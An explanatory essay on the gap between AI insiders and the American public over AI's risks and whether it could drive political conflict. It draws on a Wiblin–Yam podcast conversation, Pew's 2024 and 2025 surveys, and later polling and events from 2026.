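# The gap between AI insiders and the public over AI's risks, and the political conflict it could cause

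## The argument that the gap will lead to conflict

In September 2025 Rob Wiblin and Eileen Yam recorded a conversation about a disagreement between the people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) and the American public. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and now focuses on AI. Yam directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. In 2024 Pew asked both groups many of the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reported that 56% of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults.

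Wiblin described himself and almost everyone he talks to about AI as insiders who are "completely out of touch" with how the public feels, and he thought this could lead to conflict that people may not anticipate. In his written introduction to the episode, he warned that the coming "techlash", a broad public and political turn against technology companies, might be more severe than the industry expects. Yam, who supplied the data, would not go that far. She said she couldn't predict the outcome and that the whole thing could turn out to be a "nothing burger".

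He made the argument in pieces, as people do in conversation. Put in order, its premises are roughly these:

1. AI insiders see the technology mainly as empowerment: AI letting people do more, faster or better, than they could alone.
2. Much of the public sees disempowerment: people losing skills, work, relationships or a say over their lives because AI takes over.
3. Insiders do not realise how differently the public sees it.
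4. Job losses, or some dramatic event, turn AI into a leading political issue.
5. The debate then goes in directions that the leaders of AI companies did not expect.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence. Pollsters can measure the gap by asking both groups what they expect from AI. To test whether insiders misjudge the public, they also have to ask insiders to guess the public's answers, then compare the guesses with the actual answers. If AI has become a leading issue, voters should say it decides their vote, and candidates should choose to talk about it. The claim about unexpected directions is the hardest to check because it requires establishing what company leaders expected beforehand.

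### Who the insiders are

An AI insider is someone whose work is to research, build or sell AI. Insiders can have little in common. A professor of machine learning may never have a product to sell. An engineer at an AI company builds the product and often owns part of the company. The head of the company decides what to release and answers to Congress for it. Safety specialists in companies, universities and non-profits study how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it.

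Wiblin's argument is weaker if one treats AI insiders as a single group, because its premises are about different insiders. The claim about empowerment concerns "most people who are building these systems", while the claim about nasty surprises concerns company leaders. Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and Yam said that a large share of them were students. Wiblin remarked that a chief executive hardly has time to fill in such a survey. Pew's findings could therefore be quite wrong about executives.

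The builders may also be less optimistic than the first premise requires. Jasmine Sun, a writer who reports on the AI community in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 about her hour-long, off-the-record talks with researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models. When she asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, most said they had no idea. Almost regardless of their politics, they expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. When Sun asked why they kept building it, many said that the world would be far better after the disruption, with diseases cured and goods nearly free. Others said that someone would build it anyway, so they might as well be the ones to do it carefully and own some shares.

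Sun talked to friends, acquaintances and strangers, so her account can't be used to estimate percentages. But if it is even roughly right, the first premise needs amending, because many company researchers expect disempowerment first and empowerment later. They and the public may then agree quite closely about what will happen to jobs but disagree about whether the result is worth it. That disagreement would be harder to resolve with better information.

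Other insiders Sun met fit Wiblin's description even less well. Among start-up investors, she said, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down. A small number of influential people told her they did not much mind whether humans stay in charge. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), published in her newsletter jasmi.news, Sun recalled telling some safety specialists in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effects on work. They replied that they did not worry much about short-term harms, though she adds that some of their organisations have since changed their view.

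### What kind of gap it is

Wiblin conflates a gap in optimism with a gap in priorities. Two groups have a gap in optimism if they disagree about how good or bad AI's effects will be overall. They have a gap in priorities if they put different risks first, which they can do even if they are equally optimistic.

Two groups can rank AI's risks identically and still differ widely in their optimism about AI. Suppose the engineers at a software firm and the nurses at a hospital each score five risks by seriousness. Both groups give job loss 5, false information 4, weaker thinking skills 3, loneliness 2 and loss of human control over AI 1, for a total of 15. They then score the benefits on the same scale, and the engineers give them 25 while the nurses give them 5. Subtracting the harms from the benefits leaves the engineers at plus 10 and the nurses at minus 10.

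If the nurses also score the benefits at 25 but reverse the risk scores, so that loss of control gets 5 and job loss gets 1, both groups end at plus 10. They agree that AI is good on balance, but they will still argue about which law to pass first.

Pew's 56% and 17% measure a gap in optimism. Wiblin described a gap in priorities when he said that he shared the public's worries about skills and relationships but would not put them at the top of his own list. A company leader who underestimates the gap in optimism will be surprised by how much hostility there is, while one who misses the gap in priorities will be surprised by what the hostile people want, and may offer them a remedy for a problem they did not raise. Wiblin's last premise depends mostly on the second kind of surprise.

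The two gaps also don't have to point the same way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the head of alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. Someone with that view may well be more pessimistic than the average voter and still worry about quite different things.

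"Disempowerment" causes similar confusion. In the ordinary sense, it happens to particular people, such as a translator who loses her income, a pupil who never learns to write an essay, or a man who spends his evenings with a chatbot and stops calling his friends. Safety specialists often use the word to mean humanity as a whole losing control of its future, which belongs under existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). Wiblin used the word in the ordinary sense, though his own leading worries were closer to the specialists' sense. He also suspected that experts took Pew's question about "major harm" to mean a catastrophe while the public took it to mean a worse daily life, and Yam thought he could be right.

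But the senses are connected. Wiblin described the future he thinks people in AI companies imagine, in which humans rely on AI advisers with better judgement than their own and sometimes hand decisions over completely. A person who does this loses a little control over their own life. If nearly everybody does it, including the people who run governments and firms, the result starts to look like the wider loss of control. So a voter who says that AI is taking away her control may mean something a safety specialist would recognise, or she may only want to know whether a photograph is real.

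The reliability of Pew's two figures depends on how Pew found the people who answered. The public survey used a probability sample, meaning that Pew recruited people at random. It draws residential addresses from across the country and invites people who live there to join a panel, so nearly every US adult has some chance of selection. It then adjusts the results so that the sample matches the population on traits such as sex, education and party. Pew can therefore use the 17% of 5,410 respondents as an estimate for all US adults. A poll that anyone can join by clicking a link doesn't support such an estimate, because the people who click may be the ones with strong feelings.

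Pew could not do the same for experts, because there is no complete list of them to draw from. As McClain and colleagues point out, the 56% describes only the 1,013 experts who replied. The gap is so wide that a somewhat different group of experts probably would not close it. A group made up only of safety specialists might, but we cannot tell from this survey.

### When opinion starts to matter

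People can dislike something for years without any politician noticing if the issue lacks salience. Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes and attention, as distinct from which side they take. For example, AI has very little salience for a woman who tells a pollster that it will harm the country but votes based on rent prices.

Yam compared the many people who answer "not sure" to undecided voters, and thought news could move them either way. Wiblin, who had looked into older cases, said Americans felt good about nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s and turned against it only around the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania. He said they were nervous about genetic engineering from the start and stayed nervous. Yam replied that AI's defining public event might equally resemble the moon landing.

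The nuclear case poses a problem for Wiblin's argument that he did not mention. If his history is right, an accident was enough to turn the public against nuclear power, even without any earlier dislike of it. That suggests the dramatic event matters much more to the argument than the existing gap does. One can reply that a public already inclined to distrust AI would turn against it faster, or would interpret an ambiguous event in the worst way. Yam suggested something similar when she noted how many respondents brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Films had prepared them to fear an out-of-control computer decades before anyone used a chatbot.

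The word "techlash" began as a forecast. Adrian Wooldridge of The Economist wrote of a "coming tech-lash" in November 2013, and Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) traced the word to that article. His target was the wealth of the technology elite, who he thought had escaped the anger aimed at bankers because they made things people enjoyed, as he explained in IT Business Edge's *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite*. The word caught on in 2018, the year of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. Nicholas Thompson, then editor of Wired, dated the start of the techlash to the 2016 US elections, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Nicholas Thompson on low trust, in a high-trust environment* (2019). By August 2020, an opinion article in RealClearPolicy, *COVID-19 Killed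 the 'Techlash'* (2020), had declared it over. The investor Erik Torenberg, in *The Techlash That Never Happened*, suggested that it had mostly been a quarrel between technology companies and journalists, with the public looking on. Torenberg has an obvious interest in thinking so, but the distinction is useful because newspapers can turn against an industry without many voters doing the same.

Events in 2026 provided a first test of the later premises. Sun wrote in April that caring a lot about AI no longer went together with knowing a lot about it, and that unions, environmentalists and social conservatives in Washington were hurrying to produce AI plans. On 8 September, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that within about 36 hours the warning had drawn 142 million views on X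 and members of Congress were calling for new rules. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, said that AI needed guardrails.

This looks much like what Wiblin predicted, with two differences. First, the alarm came from inside the industry and was about extinction, which insiders themselves fear, rather than about lost skills or lonely children. Axios described the gap in nearly the opposite way from Wiblin, saying that most people find AI modestly useful while many of those who build it are frightened of where it is going. Second, the companies were by then worried that the public disliked AI, and their worst case was that both parties would rush to slow or stop it before the election. The premise that insiders misjudge the public may have been sound in 2025 but out of date a year later. Two days of alarm in Congress are also weak evidence of what people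 will care about when they vote.

### Whether the gap is the cause

Suppose that all five premises are true. It still would not follow that the gap produces the conflict, because something else might produce both.

The most obvious possible cause of conflict is money. Sun quotes the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, whose book *The Technology Trap* argues that people judge a technology by what it does to their incomes. Hand-loom weavers fought the power loom because it replaced them, while the telescope put few people out of work and met little resistance over jobs. On this view, an AI engineer is hopeful and an illustrator is angry because AI is making one richer and the other poorer. It also follows that understanding each other better would not end the conflict, since a mill owner who understood the weavers perfectly would still have put them out of work. The Council on Foreign Relations,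 a US policy institute, has published a similar forecast, in which the backlash keeps growing unless the government shares AI's gains through retraining, income support and taxes. According to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Sun for the podcast, Sun thinks much the same, and expects people to keep finding ways to express their anger until they feel they will get a share.

Sun's other explanation is anger at elites, which predates AI. She uses "AI populism" for the belief that AI is a project of out-of-touch billionaires, forced on people who never asked for it. Someone who holds this belief may find chatbots useful. He objects to the power of the people selling them, and would object even if those people shared his pessimism about AI.

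Conflict could occur even if the public agreed with insiders about the risks. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Sun, he had written online about existential risk, the main concern of safety specialists, though she does not claim to know his motive.

The gap could still do harm by itself in one way, by leading insiders to misjudge how the public will react to what they say. People who believe they are empowering everyone talk accordingly, and Wiblin noted that AI companies had spoken quite openly of replacing nearly all office workers. Sun observes that such talk appeals to investors and recruits but puts off nearly everyone else. When Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt the building of data centres, released a video against AI, it consisted largely of clips of AI executives speaking. Executives who understood their audience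 better would have given Sanders less material. But the clips were damaging partly because of what the executives were announcing, and a more tactful announcement would have left office workers just as worried about their jobs.

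## Experts and the public answer the same questions: Pew's 2024 surveys

The 56% and 17% figures come from one of several dozen questions that Pew asked both groups in 2024. The other questions matter more for Wiblin's argument, because the two groups' answers are even further apart on some of them and almost identical on others.

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults between 12 and 18 August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between 14 August and 31 October. It drew the experts, all living in the United States, from conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Some were large academic meetings, such as the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Others were trade events, such as the AI Summit New York, or meetings about fairness, health care or government. Interviewers then talked to 30 of the experts for about half an hour each. Pew weighted the public's answers but not the experts'. McClain and colleagues published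 the results in April 2025.

Pew put each question about AI's effect on a particular area of life or occupation to only about 2,700 adults and 500 experts, half of each group. A difference of two or three points on these questions therefore means very little.

### Where they disagree

In the table below, "positive" means very or somewhat positive, "likely" means extremely or very likely, and "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned. The forecasts are for the next 20 years.

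| Answer | AI experts | US adults | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to make humans more productive | 74% | 17% | 57 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| Positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% | 39 |
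| I will one day trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 13% | 38 |
| Positive effect on schools | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | 20 |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% | 15 |

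These figures match, to within a point, the full tables of answers that McClain and colleagues published. For example, 4% of adults expected a very positive effect on the country and 12% a somewhat positive one, which adds up to 16%, not 17%. Pew evidently added the exact shares before rounding.

The largest difference is about productivity, the closest Pew came to asking about empowerment. Three quarters of the experts think AI is likely to make people more productive, while 45% of the public think it unlikely. That is good evidence for Wiblin's first two premises. But according to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, only 22% of the experts think AI is likely to make humans happier, and 35% think it unlikely. Among the public, 6% think it likely.

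A third of adults were not sure whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them, against 9% of experts. These undecided people account for little of the gap between the two groups. Without them, 36% of adults and 84% of experts expect to benefit, so the difference falls only from 52 points to 48. As for AI's effect on the country, 17% of adults expect it to be positive, but only about a third expect it to be negative. Another third expect good and bad in equal measure, and the rest don't know.

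The 50-point difference on jobs is about how AI would affect the way people do their jobs, not how many jobs there will be. On the number of jobs, the groups are 25 points apart, and only 19% of experts and 5% of adults expect AI to lead to more jobs.

The disagreement often shrinks or even reverses for particular occupations. In both groups, 73% expect fewer cashiers, and the groups are within two points of each other on journalists and software engineers. The public is more pessimistic about teachers, musicians and doctors. But experts are more pessimistic about lawyers, and 62% of them expect fewer truck drivers, against 33% of the public. The gap on truck drivers probably exists because half of the experts thought the AI of 2024 would already do better than a professional at driving someone around, while only 19% of the public agreed. So the experts' high opinion of the technology makes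 them both optimistic about the economy and pessimistic about drivers' jobs.

Experts also seem to mind job losses less when they do expect them. Since 39% expect fewer jobs and only 25% are highly concerned about job loss, at least 14% expect losses without being very worried by them. Sun heard similar views from company researchers in San Francisco, many of whom foresaw mass displacement and thought the result would be worth it. One of Pew's interviewees was excited about automating code even though this competed with their own job. But another guessed that AI was creating perhaps 10 jobs for every 1,000 it took away, and asked what the truck drivers were going to do.

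### Where they agree

Experts are at least as worried as the public about false information. In McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 70% of experts and 66% of adults were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions. About one in ten in each group expected AI to be good for elections, while 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected harm.

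The two groups also appear to agree about control and regulation. Some 57% of experts and 55% of adults want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and 56% and 58% worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than that it will regulate it too much. The agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because more of the public had no opinion. Among people who gave a definite answer about control, 74% of adults and 60% of experts want more of it. The same calculation for regulation gives 73% and 67%. (In their prose McClain and colleagues swap the two groups' "not sure" shares on regulation, but the tables of answers give 21% for the public and 16% for experts.)

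More than half of the experts have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and more than half have little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. The public is only slightly more distrustful. Experts are more likely than the public to think AI's designers take poor account of the experiences and views of Black adults (just over half, compared with 38%), though many in the public had no view. Many experts therefore agree with part of the complaint that out-of-touch people are building AI.

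### Whether their priorities differ

Pew asked both groups how concerned they were about seven possible problems. If the experts were simply more optimistic than the public, they would be less worried about every problem by roughly the same amount. The table gives the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned, ordered by the public's level of concern.

| Concern | US adults | AI experts |
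|---|---|---|
| AI impersonating people | 78% | 65% |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 59% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

The public and the experts have the same top three worries, but in a different order. Job loss ranks sixth for the public and last for the experts. These rankings don't fit the idea that the public fears job loss most while experts worry about something more exotic.

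But the experts' concern drops much more steeply towards the bottom of the list. Averaged over the seven items, 63% of adults and 52% of experts are highly concerned, a difference of 11 points. The two groups are equally concerned about bias, and experts are more concerned about inaccurate information. The public is more concerned about loss of human connection, by 20 points, and about job loss, by 31. Both are forms of disempowerment in the ordinary sense. So Wiblin's claim that priorities differ holds up in a narrower form. Experts share most of the public's worries but are less concerned about these two.

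This is still a crude test of priorities, because a respondent could be extremely concerned about all seven items. Pew's list also had no item about weaker thinking skills or humanity losing control of AI, so a safety specialist whose greatest fear is extinction could not select it. The nearest question was about "major harm to humans", and if Wiblin is right that experts and the public understood those words differently, we can learn little from the 15-point difference in their answers.

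The test suggests that the agreement about regulation could break down quickly. Pew asked only whether the government would go too far or not far enough in regulating AI. A researcher worried about false information and a cashier worried about her job can both answer "not far enough" and want quite different laws. A company leader who read the 56% and the 58% as support for a shared programme could be surprised in the way Wiblin's last premise describes, though Pew's figures don't show how likely that is.

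### What experts believe about the public

Pew asked the experts to guess the public's answer to only one question, which was how often people in the United States interact with AI. Among the experts, 79% guessed "almost constantly" or "several times a day", while 27% of the public chose one of those answers about themselves. Another 43% of the public said they interacted with AI less often than several times a week, which only 4% of experts had thought typical.

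The difference of 52 points is as large as the one on personal benefit. It doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, because people often use AI without noticing, for instance when a navigation app picks a route or a website recommends a film. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that such self-reports may undercount people's exposure for this reason. But even if the experts' estimate was correct, they may have misjudged how much other people notice AI in their daily lives. The same chapter reports that the public's figure had risen from 27% to 31% by 2025.

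By 2024, nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of adults. Among those users, 61% of experts and 33% of adults found chatbots extremely or very helpful. An expert who assumed that the public felt roughly as their colleagues did would have been badly mistaken, but we don't know how many assumed this because Pew never asked experts to guess the public's hopes and fears. The surveys therefore barely test Wiblin's third premise, that insiders do not realise how differently the public sees AI.

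### The experts against one another

On some questions, male and female experts disagreed nearly as much as experts and the public did. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI's effect on the country would be positive. Men were almost twice as likely to think they would one day trust AI with important decisions (58% against 30%), and far more of them expected AI to be good for schools and the environment. Men and women were similarly worried about job loss.

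The share of experts in Pew's survey who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, 56%, was raised by a sample that was 74% men and 21% women. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's figure. Male experts were 41 points more likely than men in the public to expect a positive effect. Among women the gap was 24 points, well below the overall gap between experts and the public, though female experts were still more optimistic than men in the public.

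Where the experts worked made more difference to their trust in companies than to their optimism. Of those at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. Only 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of university experts and 59% of the public. University experts were also more likely to want more control over AI in their own lives (61% against 50%).

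So who sides with whom in a political conflict over AI depends heavily on the issue. If the conflict is over whether AI will make the country richer, most experts will be on one side and much of the public on the other. But the university experts and two fifths of the company experts are likely to side with the public if the issue is whether AI companies deserve to be trusted.

### How far to trust the expert figures

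Pew's experts are not representative of AI experts in general, as Brian Kennedy, one of the researchers, confirmed in Pew's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*. How Pew recruited them suggests who is missing.

Pew's researchers identified 8,377 people from the conference lists, found email addresses for 7,933 of them and got 1,013 completed surveys, a response rate of 12%. The first 600 invitations, sent in August 2024, produced very few replies. The team then waited for the autumn term, hoping academics would be easier to reach, rewrote the invitation, and offered a $25 gift card after a trial, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*.

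Pew's expert survey mostly reached academics. Two thirds of the experts worked at a college or university, 40% were students and 40% were under 30. Only 21%, or about 210 people, worked for a private company. McClain and colleagues don't report how many worked for the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it can only be a fraction of those 210. The beliefs of these employees matter most to the claim about builders, and the survey provides very little evidence about them.

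It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Company experts were somewhat more optimistic than academics, so a sample with more of them would probably have shown a slightly wider gap. Pew deliberately included conferences on ethics and fairness, whose speakers may be more critical of AI than the average engineer. The 88% who didn't reply could be more or less optimistic than those who did.

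A low overall response rate weakens the public survey. Of the panel members Pew invited, 91% replied, but the rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for the age, education and party of the people who remain, but not entirely for the traits that make someone willing to answer surveys for years. This problem is common in polling, and it would have to be implausibly severe to explain differences of 40 or 50 points.

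A more serious worry is that the surveys are old. The experts answered in the late summer and autumn of 2024, before that year's presidential election and well before the alarm about AI in 2026.

### A gap that was measured once

Stanford HAI's AI Index of April 2026 used Pew's 2024 figures, such as 73% against 23% on how people do their jobs, to conclude that experts and the public "disagree on nearly everything about AI’s future", apart from harm to elections and personal relationships. Stanford HAI lists the source in a footnote, and Rossi (2026) also identifies it in *When experts and the public see AI differently*. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) presented the distance between the two groups as the Index's most striking finding, but one round of surveys can't show that a gap is widening. Stanford HAI's conclusion is also too sweeping even for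 2024, given how closely the groups agreed about bias, personal control and regulation.

The Next Web compared answers to two different questions. It set the 10% of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI, a figure from a later Pew survey, beside the 56% of experts who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. In the 2024 surveys, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. The gap may well have widened since then, but nobody can tell without new answers from experts. Pew has since surveyed the public, and University College London has surveyed AI researchers, but no one seems to have asked both groups Pew's questions again.

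Stanford HAI reports two newer comparisons that use other questions. In July 2025 Elon University asked 1,005 US adults how AI would affect 12 human capacities by 2035, and the chapter compares their answers with those of experts. The public was more likely to expect harm to people's decision-making (48% against 30%) and to their ability to reflect on their own thinking (53% against 36%). About half of each group expected AI to do more harm than good to the capacity to think deeply about complex ideas (53% of the public and 50% of experts). This is some evidence against the premise that insiders see AI mainly as empowering, since half of these experts expected it to harm a skill that most of them presumably value highly.

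The other comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and members of the public to predict how fast AI will advance and spread. Experts generally expect faster progress. Their median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public's is 10%. (In its list of highlights Stanford HAI gives the experts' figure as 80%, apparently a misprint, which would turn a gap of 8 points into one of 70.)

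Experts on this panel also expect 30% of US adults to use an AI companion every day by 2040, while the public expects 20%. Yet Pew found that experts worry much less than the public about people losing touch with one another. The two projects used different experts, so the comparison is loose. But if both results hold, experts can't be less worried because they expect fewer people to use AI companions.

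## What Americans fear losing, and how their concern has grown

Pew's 2024 list of seven worries left out weaker thinking skills, but its next survey let people name the danger themselves. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 US adults to rate AI's risks and benefits for society. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reported that 57% rated the risks high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that way. Pew then asked half of the sample for the main reason behind their rating of the risks, and the other half for the main reason behind their rating of the benefits. Pew's staff sorted the answers into themes, and one answer could count towards several.

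Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 people who had rated AI's risks as high to explain why. The table shows the main themes in their answers, with figures from Pew's full published results.

| Main reason for rating AI's risks high | Share |
|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Less accurate information | 18% |
| Loss of human control over AI | 17% |
| People using AI for scams, hacking and other bad purposes | 11% |
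| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% |
| Harm to the environment | 2% |
| Inequality | 2% |

The 27% in the top row is a share of the people who already thought the risks were high, so it comes to only about 15% of all adults. Another 16% of those who saw high risks gave no reason.

Pew's label for the top theme is a little misleading. Most answers under it were about people depending on AI, thinking less or becoming lazy (22%), and only 2% mentioned losing touch with other people. Yet when Pew asked everyone directly, 50% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and 5% expected it to make them better. The figures for creative thinking were 53% and 16%. Similarly, only 9% brought up job loss here, although 56% of the public had been highly concerned about it when Pew put it on the 2024 list.

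Many people may care about jobs or friendship without naming them in Pew's open question, which asked for one main reason and about society rather than the respondent's own life. The open answers show which fear comes to mind first, while the lists show how many people share a fear once somebody mentions it. A politician looking for a slogan could reasonably rely on the open answers, and a pollster looking for a majority could rely on the lists.

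Among members of the public who rated AI's benefits high, 41% gave efficiency as their main reason and 23% cited expanding what people or technology can do, for example in medicine. Only 3% cited the economy or jobs, although most of the experts Pew surveyed had expected AI to be good for the economy.

### Losing skills and losing control

The people Pew quotes use simpler words for what Wiblin might call "disempowerment". A woman in her thirties thought that much of humanity was "inclined to seek the path of least resistance" and that people form their character by overcoming hardships. A schoolteacher in her forties feared that children would leave the difficult part of learning to AI and never develop curiosity or critical thinking.

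In both answers, people lose the skill by choosing the easy option, whereas a worker who loses her job usually has no choice. Because people choose it, the loss is hard for an AI company to address. A more accurate chatbot would help someone worried about false information but worsen the teacher's problem, because her pupils would have less reason to struggle through the work themselves.

The teacher's answer persuaded Wiblin more than the statistics did. He told Yam that he works with AI for hours every day and has never felt more empowered, because it speeds up the routine parts of his work and leaves him the harder ones. But he became less confident when he imagined his own child growing up without ever having to do a task all the way through. An adult who has a skill can delegate part of the work and keep the skill, at least for a while, but it's less clear how a child would acquire it.

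When Pew asked about this fear directly, 51% of adults were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people less able to do things on their own, while 21% were that concerned about people missing opportunities by being too reluctant to use it. Adults under 30 were more likely to be this concerned about lost abilities than those aged 65 and over (57% against 46%).

About half of the answers about control were about AI taking over, which is close to what safety specialists mean by disempowerment. The rest were more general worries that nobody controls AI. A man in his sixties, for instance, expected society to be too slow to regulate it.

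In the same survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024. Three quarters thought it very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

Yam thought this made AI different from the internet. She said that 62% of people in a 1999 Pew poll liked having access to so much information, and that those who went online had chosen to. But people often don't know when they are dealing with AI.

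### Which uses people accept

Americans are much more willing to let AI do some things than others. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 73% wanted to keep AI entirely out of advice on religious faith, 66% out of judging whether two people could fall in love, and 60% out of decisions about governing the country. But 74% would give it at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for financial crimes, and 66% in developing new medicines. No more than 35% wanted AI to play a big role in any of the ten uses Pew listed.

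Yam suggested that people accept AI for analysing large amounts of data and reject it for personal matters. This fits most of the list, but it explains the answers about the courts less well. While 61% would let AI help identify suspects in a crime, only 33% would let it help select a jury. Perhaps people accept AI more readily when they expect somebody to check its work. Similarly, in March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that for medical scans, 81% would rather rely on AI and a human together, and only 3% on AI alone, even if the AI had proved more accurate. Wiblin also wondered whether the 60% who rejected AI in government objected to officials getting help from it or only to AI making the final decision. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between the two.

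Using AI is especially risky for politicians. In a Pew survey, 71% of respondents said they would think less of a local candidate if they learned that the candidate had used AI to write a speech they liked. Only 38% said they would like a song less after learning that AI had created it.

### Five years of concern

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned, as reported in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

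| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Nearly all of the five-year rise in concern, from 37% to 52%, happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The national figure has hardly moved since then.

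Large changes among age groups cancel out in the national average. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Pew's write-up focuses on young adults and does not discuss the fall. In 2025 the margin of error was about four points for the youngest group and three for people aged 50 to 64, so a change of a few points in one group from one year to the next could be chance. Changes of 12 and 13 points over three years are too large to be chance.

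Concern about work has grown. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%.

Other pollsters found more negative attitudes toward AI in 2026. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University found that attitudes had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults.

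Pew's flat trend and these results may both be right, because Pew's question measures how many people are more concerned than excited, not how concerned they are. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now very frightened would give the same answer both times.

### Whether using AI changes people's minds

Familiarity with AI has not been enough to make Americans less worried about it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the wording slightly. The share who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Over those years, concern stayed level overall and rose most among the young, who use chatbots more than older people do.

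But we can't infer how using AI affects a person from a trend across the whole population. Suppose using a chatbot makes people calmer while news about layoffs makes everybody more anxious. If the two effects are about equally strong, the national figure will barely change, even though familiarity is calming people as its proponents expect.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared AI users with non-users in a probability sample of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, light users at most a few times, and non-users never. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

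| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are far less pessimistic about the country, but no less pessimistic about jobs or privacy. This seems reasonable, since someone who uses a chatbot every day learns whether it is helpful, but learns little about whether her employer will replace her with one or what the company does with her data. Using AI more may therefore make people more accepting of it in some respects without reducing their fear of losing work.

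Even the differences in the top rows don't prove that using AI makes people like it. People who expect good things from AI are more likely to try it, and those who dislike it may avoid it on principle. Adults under 30 use AI more than people over 65 do, yet they are more likely to expect it to be bad for the country (47% compared with 30%).

The best test would be to follow the same people over time and see whether those who start using AI come to view it more favourably. Annenberg could run a short version of this test, because it interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. But it has published only the group's average change, and the change in views of AI's effect on the country was too small to distinguish from zero.

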